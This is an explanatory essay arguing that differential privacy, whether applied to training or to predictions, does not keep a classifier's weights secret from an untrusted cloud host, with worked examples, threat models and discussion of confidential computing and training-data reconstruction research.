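# Differential privacy and the secrecy of model weights on an untrusted cloud host

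## The setting: a private classifier on someone else's computer

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. A bank might use one to flag fraudulent payments, and a hospital might use one to pick out suspicious moles in photographs. The sorting rules of a modern classifier come from a training procedure, which runs through many labelled examples and adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the program's answers mostly match the labels. The architecture is the fixed sequence of operations that uses these weights. Together, the weights and the architecture determine everything the classifier computes, so anyone who has both can run it without paying, probe it for weaknesses or retrain it for another purpose.

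Many companies that train such a model run it on machines rented from a cloud provider, so the weights are on hardware that someone else controls. One idea for keeping them secret is differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee, achieved by adding random noise, that limits how much any one record in a dataset can affect an algorithm's output. Other candidates are special hardware, encryption that allows computation on encrypted data, and protocols that divide the weights among several machines. Judging any of these requires knowing who is hiding what from whom, and how much the other side can see.

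### Three parties and three secrets

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes three parties. The model owner trained the classifier and wants to keep its weights and architecture secret from the other two. The customer sends inputs, receives predictions, and wants to keep both private. The host supplies the machines and has a commercial interest in assuring the others that it cannot read what they put on its machines. The weights end up on the host's hardware whether it rents out bare infrastructure, on which the owner installs its own software, or sells a finished prediction service.

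The training data are also secret. They may describe patients or account holders who never deal with the host, and the host never needs to receive them.

A technique can protect one of these secrets and leave another unprotected. The secrets are easy to confuse because papers often treat the model's owner and the host as the same party. *FHEON* (2025), a framework for running neural networks on encrypted inputs, leaves the weights readable on the server, on the grounds that the service provider typically owns or maintains the model. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) likewise assumes that a cloud provider holds the language model and a client has sensitive prompts. If a company rents its server, a proof that such a system hides the customer's input does not show that the company's weights are hidden from the host.

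### The path of one prediction

The simplest useful classifier has a single layer. The input is a list of *d* numbers, *x*. The weights are a table *W*, with one row per category, and a list of offsets *b*. The machine computes *Wx + b*, which gives one score per category, and picks the category with the highest score. A deep network repeats this computation many times, with a simple nonlinear function between layers.

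Before the service starts, the weights are stored in a file on the host's disk. Encryption at rest protects that file, so someone who steals the disk can't read the weights without the key. When the service starts, its software fetches the file over the provider's network, where encryption in transit protects it from anyone tapping the line. The software then gets the key from a key management service, a system that stores keys and controls who may use them, and decrypts the file in main memory. It copies the weights to the GPU, the processor that does the multiplications, and they normally stay in the GPU's memory while the service runs. When a customer's input arrives over an encrypted connection, the software decrypts it, the GPU computes the scores, and the software returns the answer.

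| Stage | Where the weights are | Readable in ordinary hosting? |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Host's disk | No (encryption at rest) |
| Fetching | Host's network | No (encryption in transit) |
| Loading | Main memory | Yes |
| Transfer to the GPU | Connection between the two processors | Yes |
| Multiplication | GPU memory and compute cores | Yes |

The last three rows are there because an ordinary processor needs unencrypted numbers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that the operations of a neural network require direct access to the weight and input values. Protecting the values at this stage is called encryption in use, and it requires either special hardware or special cryptography. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes the decryption of weights during use as a window of vulnerability. A classifier that answers customers around the clock is continuously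 exposed in this way.

When the host itself is the adversary, even the protections in the first two rows are weaker than they seem. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the owner uses the provider's own key service, the provider has physical and network access to that service and could bypass its policies to decrypt the weights. The owner can avoid this by keeping the keys on its own premises, but the software must still decrypt the weights in the host's memory before it can use them.

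It is also not enough to hide the weights but leave the intermediate results visible. *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft paper on splitting a model between a trusted and an untrusted machine, shows that someone who sees a layer's input and output has a linear equation in the unknown weights, at least where the nonlinear function has no effect or can be inverted. Enough such equations determine the weights completely. In the one-layer classifier, an input of all zeros returns *b*, and an input with a 1 in the first place and zeros elsewhere returns the first column of *W* plus *b*. With *d* + 1 inputs of this kind, an observer can recover all of *W* and *b*.

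### How much power the host has

The mildest adversary in the cryptographic literature is the honest-but-curious party, which follows the agreed procedure but tries to learn all it can from what it sees. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* argues that this assumption suits cloud providers because their business depends on customers' trust, and any discovered tampering would destroy it. The argument is reasonable for the company as a whole, but weaker for an administrator with a grudge or an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account, since neither bears the company's loss.

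In ordinary hosting, though, even the mild adversary can get the weights. Jain and colleagues define a party's "view" as its local state plus the messages it receives. The local state of a host that runs an unprotected classifier includes *W*, so an administrator can obtain the weights by copying the rented machine's memory, without changing anything.

A malicious operator goes further and alters the software. It might switch on debugging features, or replace the program that requests the decryption key with one that requests the same key and then writes the weights to disk. The owner therefore needs evidence of which code is running, such as attestation, a signed statement from the hardware. If the host does part of a calculation for a trusted machine, it can also return wrong results on purpose, so Jain and colleagues add a separate requirement that the trusted side should accept a wrong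 result with at most a small probability *t*.

A cloud provider also has physical access to the hardware by default, because it owns the building. A technician can attach a probe to the wires between chips, or try a cold boot attack, which reads data that linger in memory chips after the power goes off. Physical access deserves its own grade because commercial defences often don't cover it, so a defence that keeps out an administrator may do nothing against a technician. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, note that the threat models of commercial AI accelerators exclude physical attacks.

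### Weight secrecy as a guessing game

Cryptographers usually define secrecy through a game. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026) sets out the standard version in an introduction to electronic voting. An adversary picks two messages, a challenger encrypts one of them at random, and the adversary guesses which one. The encryption is secure if no efficient adversary guesses correctly significantly more than half the time.

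Kim and Lee (2026), in *Shuffling is Not Enough*, adapt the game to models. The adversary names two models, (*W*₀, *b*₀) and (*W*₁, *b*₁). The challenger draws a random bit β, installs the corresponding model and lets the adversary interact with it. The adversary then announces a guess, β′. Its advantage is

Adv = | 2 · Pr[β′ = β] − 1 |

An adversary that is right half the time has an advantage of 0, one that is right three-quarters of the time has 0.5, and one that is always right has 1. A real host does not know the weights in advance, but it may know something about them, for example that the classifier is a retrained version of a public model. Letting the adversary choose the models covers such cases, because a scheme that withstands a fully informed adversary also withstands a partly informed one.

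Kim and Lee's adversary is a customer, who sees only responses to queries. The same game applies to an untrusted host, which sees much more: disk, memory, network traffic, and any inputs and outputs that pass through in readable form. Under ordinary hosting, the host reads *W* from memory, compares it with the two candidates and wins every time, so its advantage is 1, the worst possible score.

The game needs adjusting because a host can always sign up as a customer, submit an input on which the two models disagree, and win without access to the weights. No hosting technique can prevent this while the classifier still gives the public useful answers. One remedy is to allow only pairs of models that agree on every input the adversary submits. Jain and colleagues instead ask whether the host learns anything beyond the inputs, the outputs and the part of the model it received openly. They test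 this with a simulator, an algorithm that gets only those items and must produce a fake record of the host's view. If no efficient observer can tell the fake record from the real one, the host learned nothing extra.

The owner mainly fears that someone will steal the weights, but preventing full recovery is a weaker goal than security in the guessing game. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) compare the two goals in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, for schemes that publish weights in a disguised form. Anyone who can recover the weights can also win the guessing game by checking which candidate they match, so security in the guessing game implies security against recovery. The reverse isn't true, because a scheme could expose half the weights and still count as secure against full recovery. Yang and colleagues consider protection against recovery alone too weak for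 practical use.

### Exact copies and working copies

A thief may not need the exact weights, because a copy that performs about as well is enough for most commercial purposes. Different sets of weights can also compute the same function. In a network with several layers, for example, reordering the units inside a layer and adjusting the next layer to match leaves the predictions unchanged.

Jain and colleagues quantify "about as well" by calling one model an ε-approximation of another if its expected error is at most (1 + ε) times the other's. (This ε is unrelated to the epsilon of differential privacy.) If the owner's classifier is wrong on 4% of inputs, a copy with ε = 0.1 is wrong on at most 4.4%, a difference few buyers would notice.

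A thief may also not need an exact or complete copy of the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of how to protect the most capable models from theft, points out that models stored at 4 bits per weight perform decently, so a thief with only a coarse version of each number may still have a useful model. It adds that in some architectures, even a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. Any defence that works by blurring the weights therefore has to blur them enough to make the copy perform badly, not just enough to hide the exact values.

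An attacker can also get a working copy of the model without reading its weights, by sending many queries and training or calculating a copy from the answers. Both customers and the host can attempt this, which is called model extraction. Jain and colleagues treat such attacks as the baseline, and call a split of the model safe if having a share of it doesn't help the host build a better copy than it could from queries alone. Limiting customers' queries and keeping the host from reading memory therefore address separate problems for the owner, and neither can replace the other.

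### What protects weights today

A company that uses none of the special techniques relies on contracts, access controls and the provider's isolation of each client's machines from other clients' machines. Some of these promises are substantial. Amazon designed its Nitro System, the platform its rented machines run on, to prevent access by its own operators, and wrote that guarantee into its service terms. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that a third party has verified the design, but they note that outsiders generally find such controls hard to check. They add that restricting access to the machines typically leaves in place a control plane, the administrative interfaces through which staff can duplicate or reconfigure a service.

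RAND ranks protections on a scale from SL1 to SL5, according to the attackers they can likely stop. SL1 and SL2 call largely for ordinary good practice, such as encryption in storage and on the network, access logs and multifactor authentication. At both levels, the guarded data centres of standard cloud providers count as adequate physical security. These protections are meant to stop outsiders and the owner's own staff, and they rely on the provider as part of the defence.

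That changes at SL4, which should withstand most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups. The weights must sit on separate machines, in a room not shared with the provider's other clients, and the hardware must limit how much data can leave. RAND also asks for confidential computing, which means running the model in a trusted execution environment, an area of hardware that the machine's operator is not meant to be able to read. The environment must resist physical attack, generate its own encryption key, and run only audited, signed code that outputs only the model's response. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet the storage requirements, though a more customized service might.

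SL5 is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The weights are kept either on a completely isolated network or inside tamperproof devices that can run the model but cannot output its weights. In 2024, RAND judged that this level could not yet be achieved. Thiergart and colleagues, whose task force aims to make it attainable by 2028 or 2029, assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts and a budget of up to $1 billion.

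RAND wrote these levels for models that fill terabytes, and some of the measures do not suit a small classifier. One of its examples for SL3 is a server whose output channel for researchers passes at most 400 kilobytes an hour. A terabyte would take centuries to leave at that rate. ResNet-20, an image classifier on which Kim and Lee test their attack, has about 270,000 weights, which would take under three hours at four bytes each, or about twenty minutes at 4 bits each. A cap proportional to the model's size does not suit a small classifier either. RAND suggests for SL4 that no more than about 5% of the size of the weights should leave in a year. For ResNet-20 that is about 54 kilobytes, or 13,500 four-byte scores, which a busy service could use up in a morning.

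Confidential computing does not depend on model size in this way. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked it fourth in importance among AI security priorities. Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Amazon and Anthropic, are working to bring it into production, but Gekker and colleagues describe the gap between demonstrations and production systems as substantial.

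## What differential privacy promises, and to whom

Confidential computing keeps the host out of part of its own machine. Differential privacy instead assumes that an adversary will see the result of a computation, so the result should reveal little about any one record in the data. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced it in 2006 for statistical databases such as a census, where the goal is to publish totals without exposing the people counted. Older methods failed at this. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues, 2025) describes how a researcher put names to "anonymous" medical records by matching them with voter registration data, and how researchers at the US Census Bureau rebuilt individual records from the published summaries of the 2010 census.

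### The definition

The guarantee applies to an algorithm, *M*, that takes a dataset and returns a partly random output. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one record. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours *D* and *D*′ and every set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

When δ = 0 and ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.72. A result that has a 10% chance of appearing when a patient's record is absent then has between a 3.7% and a 27% chance when the record is present. At ε = 0.1, the range narrows to between 9% and 11%. Someone who sees the result therefore learns little about whether the record was there, even if they know every other record in the dataset.

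The δ is an allowance for failure, and it has to be very small. An algorithm that picked one of *n* records at random and published it in full would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/*n*. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, therefore prefer a δ below 1/*n*.

The definition resembles the guessing game for model secrecy, except that the adversary guesses which of two neighbouring datasets produced the output. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) gives the limits that ε and δ place on the adversary's error rates. With δ = 0, these limits imply that the adversary is right at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) of the time. This maximum is 73% at ε = 1 (an advantage of 0.46), 88% at ε = 2 (0.76) and 99.995% at ε = 10. A cipher would be worthless if an adversary could guess correctly 73% of the time, because an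 encrypted message should be useless to anyone without the key. Differential privacy allows such odds because its output has to stay informative.

The strength of a guarantee also depends on what counts as a neighbour. Karmitsa and colleagues list three conventions: adding or removing a record, replacing it with another, or setting it to a default value. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so an algorithm with ε = 1 for additions and removals may have only ε = 2 for replacements. The unit that the guarantee covers matters too. If it covers single entries and a patient has five entries in a hospital's data, the limit for the patient is 5ε.

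Under all of these conventions, the neighbours are sets of data. The definition does not hide the output, which the adversary simply receives.

### Calibrating the noise

The amount of noise depends on the calculation's sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change the answer. If a hospital counts its patients with diabetes, adding or removing one person changes the count by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1. The Laplace mechanism draws noise from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked curve centred on zero. The distribution's scale, which is also the average size of the noise, is the sensitivity divided by ε. At ε = 0.5, the average size of the noise is 2, so the hospital might publish a true count of 120 as 118 or 123.

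This scale works because the height of the Laplace curve falls by a factor of e with each scale length from the centre. One record can shift the centre by at most ε scale lengths, so it changes the probability of any published number by a factor of at most e^ε. The Gaussian mechanism uses bell-shaped noise and needs a δ above zero. Either guarantee can fail in software. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal note that computer rounding leaves gaps in the numbers textbook Laplace code can produce, and that a few queries to such code are enough to break the guarantee.

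Two properties make the definition practical. The first is composition, which means that privacy losses add up when an algorithm uses the same data repeatedly. An analyst who asks for the diabetes count 100 times, with fresh noise each time, can average the answers and get close to the true count. At ε = 0.5 per answer, simple addition gives a total ε of 50, which is practically no protection. Designers therefore set a privacy budget and track how much of it they have used with a procedure called a privacy accountant.

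The other property is post-processing, which means that no computation on a differentially private output can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the protected data again. An adversary can round the output, combine it with other databases or feed it into another model, now or in twenty years, and the same ε applies.

### Who sees the raw data

In the central model of differential privacy, a trusted curator holds the raw records and adds noise before publishing anything. A company that trains a classifier on its own premises is such a curator, and the host is one of the outsiders who receive the published result. If the company instead rents the host's machines for training, the host can read the raw records in memory, and the guarantee does not cover that access.

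In the local model, each person randomises their own record before sending it, so there is no trusted curator. In a simple version, people answer a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 3/4 and falsely otherwise, which gives an ε of ln 3, or about 1.1. Google used a local method called RAPPOR to collect usage data from its Chrome browser, and Microsoft collects Windows data in a similar way. The local model is less accurate than the central one. For a count among 10,000 people, the 3/4 rule produces a typical error of about 87, compared with 1.3 for central Laplace noise at the same ε. Distributed models, such as those where an intermediary shuffles many people's reports, lie between the local and central models.

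The local model of differential privacy assumes an untrusted collector, but it still lets that collector read the finished statistic or model, because the protocol exists to compute that result for the collector. It therefore does not keep a model's weights secret from an untrusted host.

Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal also describe pan-privacy, which requires an algorithm to stay private even if an adversary sees its internal state, as a host that reads memory could. Again, the requirement is that the internal state should look similar for slightly different input data, so a system could meet it with its weights readable in memory.

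### Four places to add noise

In machine learning, the dataset *D* is normally the training data. Noise can enter at four points.

| Noise on | When | What becomes safe to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Once, after training | The weights and anything computed from them |
| Training objective | Once, before training | The weights and anything computed from them |
| Gradients | At every training step | The weights, including all intermediate versions |
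| Predictions | At every answer | The answers, up to a budget |

The term "output perturbation" is ambiguous because researchers use it for both the first row and the last. The output is a set of weights if the algorithm is the training procedure, and a prediction if it is the finished classifier. The terms "weight noise" and "prediction noise" avoid the confusion.

### Weight noise in a logistic regression

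Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, worked out weight noise for simple classifiers, including logistic regression. This is a one-layer classifier with two categories and one weight per input feature, which converts its score into a probability. Training finds the list of weights, *f*, that minimises

*J*(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ log(1 + exp(−*y*ᵢ *f*·*x*ᵢ)) + (Λ/2) ‖*f*‖²

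Here *n* is the number of records, *x*ᵢ is the input in record *i*, and *y*ᵢ is its label, +1 or −1. The first term penalises wrong answers. The second, called regularisation, penalises large weights, and Λ sets its strength.

Suppose a company has 10,000 records, scaled so that each input has a length of at most 1. It chooses Λ = 0.01 and ε = 1, and its classifier has 50 weights. To calibrate the noise, it needs to know how far one record can move the weights. Each record contributes at most 1/*n* to the slope of the first term of *J*, so replacing one changes the slope by at most 2/*n*. Regularisation makes *J* curve upwards by at least Λ in every direction, which keeps the minimum from moving by more than the change in slope divided by Λ:

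2 / (*n*Λ) = 2 / (10,000 × 0.01) = 0.02

The company then draws a random list of 50 numbers, *b*, and publishes *f* + *b*. All directions of *b* are equally likely, and the probability density at *b* is proportional to exp(−(*n*Λε/2)‖*b*‖), which here is exp(−50‖*b*‖). If two neighbouring datasets lead to the same published weights, the lengths of their noise lists differ by at most 0.02. The densities therefore differ by a factor of at most exp(50 × 0.02) = e, as ε = 1 requires.

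The length of *b* follows a gamma distribution with a mean of 50 × 0.02 = 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.14. On average, the noise is 50 times as long as the largest shift one record can cause. The factor of 50 is the number of weights, so a classifier with more weights needs longer noise. More data shortens the noise. With 100,000 records and the same Λ, the mean length falls to 0.1.

The noise makes the company's model less accurate. For an input of length 1, it typically moves the total score by about 0.14, enough to change a probability of 50% to 53% or 54%. Chaudhuri and colleagues found that adding noise to the training objective instead usually reduces accuracy less. Their method adds a random tilt, *b*·*f*/*n*, to *J* before minimising it. With the same figures, the tilt moves the weights by at most about 1 on average, and by less in directions where the training data make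 *J* curve more steeply.

With either method, the guarantee makes the weights safe to publish. The company could post all 50 numbers on its website, and the limit on what anyone can learn about a single record would still hold. Noise meant to hide the weights themselves would have to be calibrated differently, with two models as the neighbouring inputs.

### DP-SGD

The bound of 0.02 depends on a training objective with a single lowest point, which deep networks do not have. Abadi and colleagues observe that there is usually no tight estimate of how a deep network's final weights depend on the training data. Adding enough noise to those weights to cover the worst case would ruin the model. They therefore add noise during training, using differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD).

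Ordinary stochastic gradient descent repeatedly takes a random sample of examples and computes a gradient, the direction in which the weights should change to reduce the error on them. It then moves the weights a small step that way. DP-SGD changes each step as follows:

1. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the sample.
2. Shrink any gradient longer than a fixed limit, *C*, to length *C*.
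3. Add up the gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ*C* to every coordinate.
4. Divide by the sample size and move the weights.

The shrinking, known as clipping, bounds one record's influence, which deep networks otherwise leave unbounded. An accountant then adds up the privacy loss over all the steps. Abadi and colleagues give an example with 10,000 steps, each on a random 1% of the data, with σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001. The best general composition theorem of the time gave a total ε of 9.34. Their accountant, which uses the exact shape of the noise, gave 1.26.

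"Deep Learning with Differential Privacy" considers models that run on mobile phones, where anyone can take the software apart. It therefore assumes an adversary who knows the training procedure, has the model's parameters, and may even control all but one of the training records. An untrusted host that reads the weights from memory fits this description well. But the analysis assumes the adversary already has the weights, and DP-SGD does nothing to prevent the host from getting them.

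### Prediction noise and its different adversary

Private training tends to reduce accuracy, so *Privacy-preserving Prediction* (2018) explored a weaker goal, in which only the answers are differentially private. The owner can split the training data into parts, train an ordinary model on each part and publish a noisy vote of the models. Each record affects only one model, so it changes at most one vote.

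*Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts private training, which protects the training data even when the adversary has all the weights, with private prediction, which requires that the adversary can only query the model. *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) states that in private prediction the model itself has no privacy protection. If someone steals the weights of such a model, the training data also lose their privacy guarantee.

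A further drawback is that every answer uses some of the privacy budget. *Privacy-preserving Prediction* recommends the approach for cases where each user asks few questions and users do not pool their answers. *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (van der Maaten, 2020) compared the alternatives experimentally and found that private training did better in a wide range of settings, even when the goal was only to protect predictions. By the post-processing property, a privately trained model can answer any number of questions without further privacy loss for the training data.

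### VaultGemma: private training, public weights

Google's technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with a billion weights, which the company trained from scratch with DP-SGD and released for anyone to download. Google applied the method from the start because many developers use it only when they adapt an existing model to a new task, which leaves the original training data unprotected. Likewise, if a company builds its classifier on a public model, its guarantee will cover its own records but not the data the public model learned from earlier.

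VaultGemma's stated guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ applies only to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. Google packed several short documents into one sequence and split long documents across several. It also included some documents in the training mixture up to seven times, and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate units. If a document appears in seven sequences, the limit on ε for the whole document is seven times as high, at 14. A private fact that appears on hundreds of web pages has practically no formal protection.

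In a test, the model reproduced less of its training text than the formal worst case would suggest. Google took about a million samples of that text, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. Google found no exact or near-exact matches, whereas every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had reproduced some of its training text.

VaultGemma performed much worse than Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. It scored 11% against 40% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and 52% against 71% on ARC-E, a set of science questions. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also found VaultGemma less accurate when writing about scientific topics, with an average factual score of 39.5% against 50.4%. The noise accounts for only part of the gap, since VaultGemma also uses the older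 architecture and training recipe of Gemma 2. Google estimates that the loss equals roughly five years of progress.

### What stolen weights reveal about the training data

If an owner's weights are stolen, differentially private training limits what the thief can learn about any one training record. This can be valuable because weights can contain a surprising amount of information about the data. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that ordinary training is not differentially private for any ε. The best weights combine the training records closest to the boundary between categories, so changing one of those records visibly changes the weights.

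Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, turned this relationship into an attack. When certain networks have trained for long enough, their weights, θ, approximately satisfy

θ = Σ λᵢ *y*ᵢ ∇Φ(θ; *x*ᵢ)

where Φ(θ; *x*ᵢ) is the network's score for training image *x*ᵢ, ∇ denotes its gradient with respect to the weights, *y*ᵢ is the label, and λᵢ is a coefficient that is zero except for images near the boundary. A thief knows θ but not the images or the coefficients. The attack starts from random images and adjusts them until the two sides match.

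Haim and colleagues tested it on a network trained on 500 small photographs to tell animals from vehicles. The network had about 4 million weights, which gave 4 million equations for 1.5 million unknown pixel values. They recovered close copies of many of the photographs without querying the network.

Later work extended the attack and showed its limits. *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) made it work with more than two categories, more standard training methods and 5,000 training images. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) found that reconstructions from 100 data points improved as the network became wider. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proved that the equations can have infinitely many false solutions, some arbitrarily far from the real data. A thief needs some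 prior knowledge, such as the range of possible pixel values, to find the true solutions. A host that knows what kind of business its client runs may well have such knowledge.

The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects how much a network leaks. *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum, 2026) compared three common optimisers and found that networks trained with Muon generally leaked the most and those trained with Adam the least. Habani and colleagues do not present Adam as a formal privacy guarantee, and an owner should not treat it as one, since a different attack might succeed where theirs failed.

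These experiments all used small networks and at most a few thousand training images, so they do not show that a thief could rebuild a bank's customer records from a production classifier. The case for differential privacy is that its guarantee doesn't depend on which attacks people have invented. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (2023) explains that the guarantee limits how well any attack can determine whether a record was in the training data, and therefore how well any attack can reconstruct it. But it also found that ε alone does not determine the risk, since reconstruction succeeded at different rates in training runs with the same ε but different settings.

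Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, calculate the risk more directly. They assume an adversary who sees the weights after every training step and knows all the other records and the population the records come from. From the noise settings, they compute the maximum number of bits training can reveal about a record. They convert this into a minimum average error for any reconstruction, as a fraction of the error from guessing the population average. If a record consisted of 50 independent, normally distributed numbers of equal spread and training revealed 10 bits about it, the minimum would be 2^(−10/50), or 87% of the error from guessing the average. On four image collections, including photographs of faces, they could still guarantee some reconstruction error at ε above 10, a range practitioners usually consider weak. The same minimum applies to a host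 that obtains only the final weights, because it has less information than their adversary.

Differential privacy does not hide what is true of the training data as a whole. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. The latest edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), reports that differential privacy has failed to stop attacks that estimate properties of groups in the training data. A thief might therefore learn what share of a bank's customers had defaulted, even if no individual customer was exposed. The catalogue also warns that organisations often choose a large ε to preserve accuracy. The 2020 US census used an ε of 19.61, which allows the probability of a result to change by a factor of about 330 million. The catalogue recommends testing the actual leakage,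 for example by planting artificial records in the training data and checking whether the model's output reveals them.

According to the NIST catalogue, differential privacy offers no guarantee against model extraction because it is "designed to protect the training data, not the model". Vassilev and colleagues were writing about attackers with query access, but their reason also applies to a host that reads the weights from memory. For example, VaultGemma meets the definition of differential privacy with an ε of 2, and anyone can download its weights.

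## Why noise on the predictions hides nothing from the host

Prediction noise exists to protect the training data, but an owner might hope that it also hides the weights. Predictions are all that the service sends out, so if every prediction is slightly off, outsiders should have trouble working out the exact model. Whatever this reasoning is worth against customers, it fails against the host:

1. To compute a prediction in the ordinary way, the host's machine must hold the weights in a form it can use.
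2. The software adds noise to the prediction after that computation.
3. The host can read its own machine's memory.

The noise therefore alters what customers see and leaves the host's view of the weights unchanged.

### A classifier with three weights

Suppose a bank's classifier flags suspicious payments using three yes-or-no features: whether the payment is large, whether the payer has paid this recipient before, and whether the money goes abroad. The weights are 2.0, −1.5 and 0.5, and the bias, a fixed offset, is −0.3. The classifier flags a payment if its score is above zero. For a payment with all three features, the input is (1, 1, 1) and the score is

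2.0 × 1 − 1.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 − 0.3 = 0.7

Before releasing the score, the software adds noise drawn from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 0.5. If the noise is 0.4, the customer receives a score of 1.1.

| Item | Can the customer see it? | Can the host see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Input (1, 1, 1) | Yes | Yes |
| Weights (2.0, −1.5, 0.5) | No | Yes |
| Bias −0.3 | No | Yes |
| Exact score 0.7 | No | Yes |
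| Noise 0.4 | No | Yes |
| Released score 1.1 | Yes | Yes |

The customer can't tell whether 1.1 is a true score of 0.7 with noise of 0.4 or a true score of 1.3 with noise of −0.2. The host can, because it has the weights and the bias, and it can also use them to score payments that no customer has submitted. For example, a large foreign payment to a new recipient scores 2.0 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 2.2. The host's copy is more accurate than the service the bank sells because its scores contain no noise.

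Adding more noise hurts the customers and hides nothing from the host, which reads the same four numbers whatever the scale of the noise. At a scale of 0.5, the noise pushes the score of 0.7 below zero about 12% of the time, and the bank then misses a payment that its own model would have flagged. At a scale of 5, this happens 43% of the time.

The definition of differential privacy leads to the same conclusion if one applies it to the host's view, with two models as the neighbouring inputs instead of two datasets. Let *S* be the set of all views in which the weights in memory are (2.0, −1.5, 0.5). If the bank has installed this model, the host's view is in *S* with probability 1. If it has installed a model with any other weights, the probability is 0. The definition then requires

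1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ

so δ must be 1, and a guarantee with δ = 1 allows complete disclosure. No choice of ε or of prediction noise changes this, and the host still wins the guessing game for model secrecy every time.

### How private prediction uses the weights

The most direct form of prediction noise that van der Maaten and Hannun tested computes the exact scores first and then adds a random amount to them. For a two-category classifier like the logistic regression described earlier, the average size of the noise is

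2*B* / (*n*Λε)

where *B* is the number of answers the owner plans to give, *n* is the number of training records and Λ is the strength of the regularisation. With 10,000 records, Λ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the average noise is 0.02 for a single answer and 2 for each of 100 answers. The formula measures how far one training record could move the scores, and it would give the same amount of noise for a model whose weights were already public.

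The exact score has to be computed before noise can be added to it. The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines notes on his blog, *Ted is writing things*, that a party can add noise to a true count only if it knows that count.

Methods that publish a noisy vote of several models expose even more to the host. *Auditing Private Prediction* (2024) explains that the software adds noise only to the vote counts, and that the models themselves are ordinary. Van der Maaten and Hannun used 256 models in most of their experiments with such a method. A host running this service would have all 256 and could compute the exact vote by leaving out the noise.

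The method in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* adds no noise to the predictions. It uses several language models, each adapted to a different part of a private text collection. For each query, each model in a random selection computes probabilities for the next word. The software moves each set of probabilities closer to those of a public model, averages the results and picks a word at random according to the average. This random choice comes after the private models have run, so the machine needs their weights just as it would without privacy protection.

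### An adversary outside the machine

Research on private prediction assumes an adversary who can only send queries. *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* justifies this by noting that most commercial language models run in the cloud, where users reach them only through a programming interface. On this view, private training is too pessimistic because it protects against an adversary who has the weights. This reasoning is sound for customers, but running a model in the cloud also puts its weights on the host's machines, which gives the host access to them.

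More recently, Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026) made the same assumption in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*. They measured how much a model's answers vary when its training set changes, then added just enough noise to limit the information each answer gives about the training set. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, their classifier could answer a million queries with 87.79% accuracy. An adversary who saw all the answers could correctly tell whether a given photograph was in the training set at most 51.08% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

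This is a strong result for the training data. But Zhu and colleagues assume that the adversary has no side-channel access to the secret training set, meaning it can learn about the set only through its queries and the answers. A host that reads the model from memory has another source of information, so the 51.08% limit doesn't apply to it. Even if the assumption held, the limit would apply only to membership in the training set, not to the secrecy of the weights.

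### Privacy and security as separate problems

In NIST's *Threat Models for Differential Privacy*, Joseph Near and David Darais consider a simple program that adds Laplace noise to a statistic. They write that differential privacy gives no protection if someone hacks the server that holds the sensitive data, because "it only protects the output of our program".

Near and Darais treat privacy and security as separate issues. Privacy, in their sense, is about what people can infer from the data an organisation releases, while security is about who has access to the data in the first place. A hospital with a well-guarded database can still expose patients through the statistics it publishes. Carefully adding noise to those statistics can protect patients from such inferences, but it doesn't stop a hacker from stealing the whole database.

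Keeping weights from a host is a security problem in this sense, since the host can get them without inferring anything from the predictions. The host already controls the server, which a hacker would first have to break into.

NIST (2023) says in its draft guidelines for evaluating differential privacy that the central model's guarantee becomes meaningless if the curator is untrustworthy. When a company adds noise to its predictions on rented machines, the host has all the access a curator has, so the company would have to trust the party it wants to keep out.

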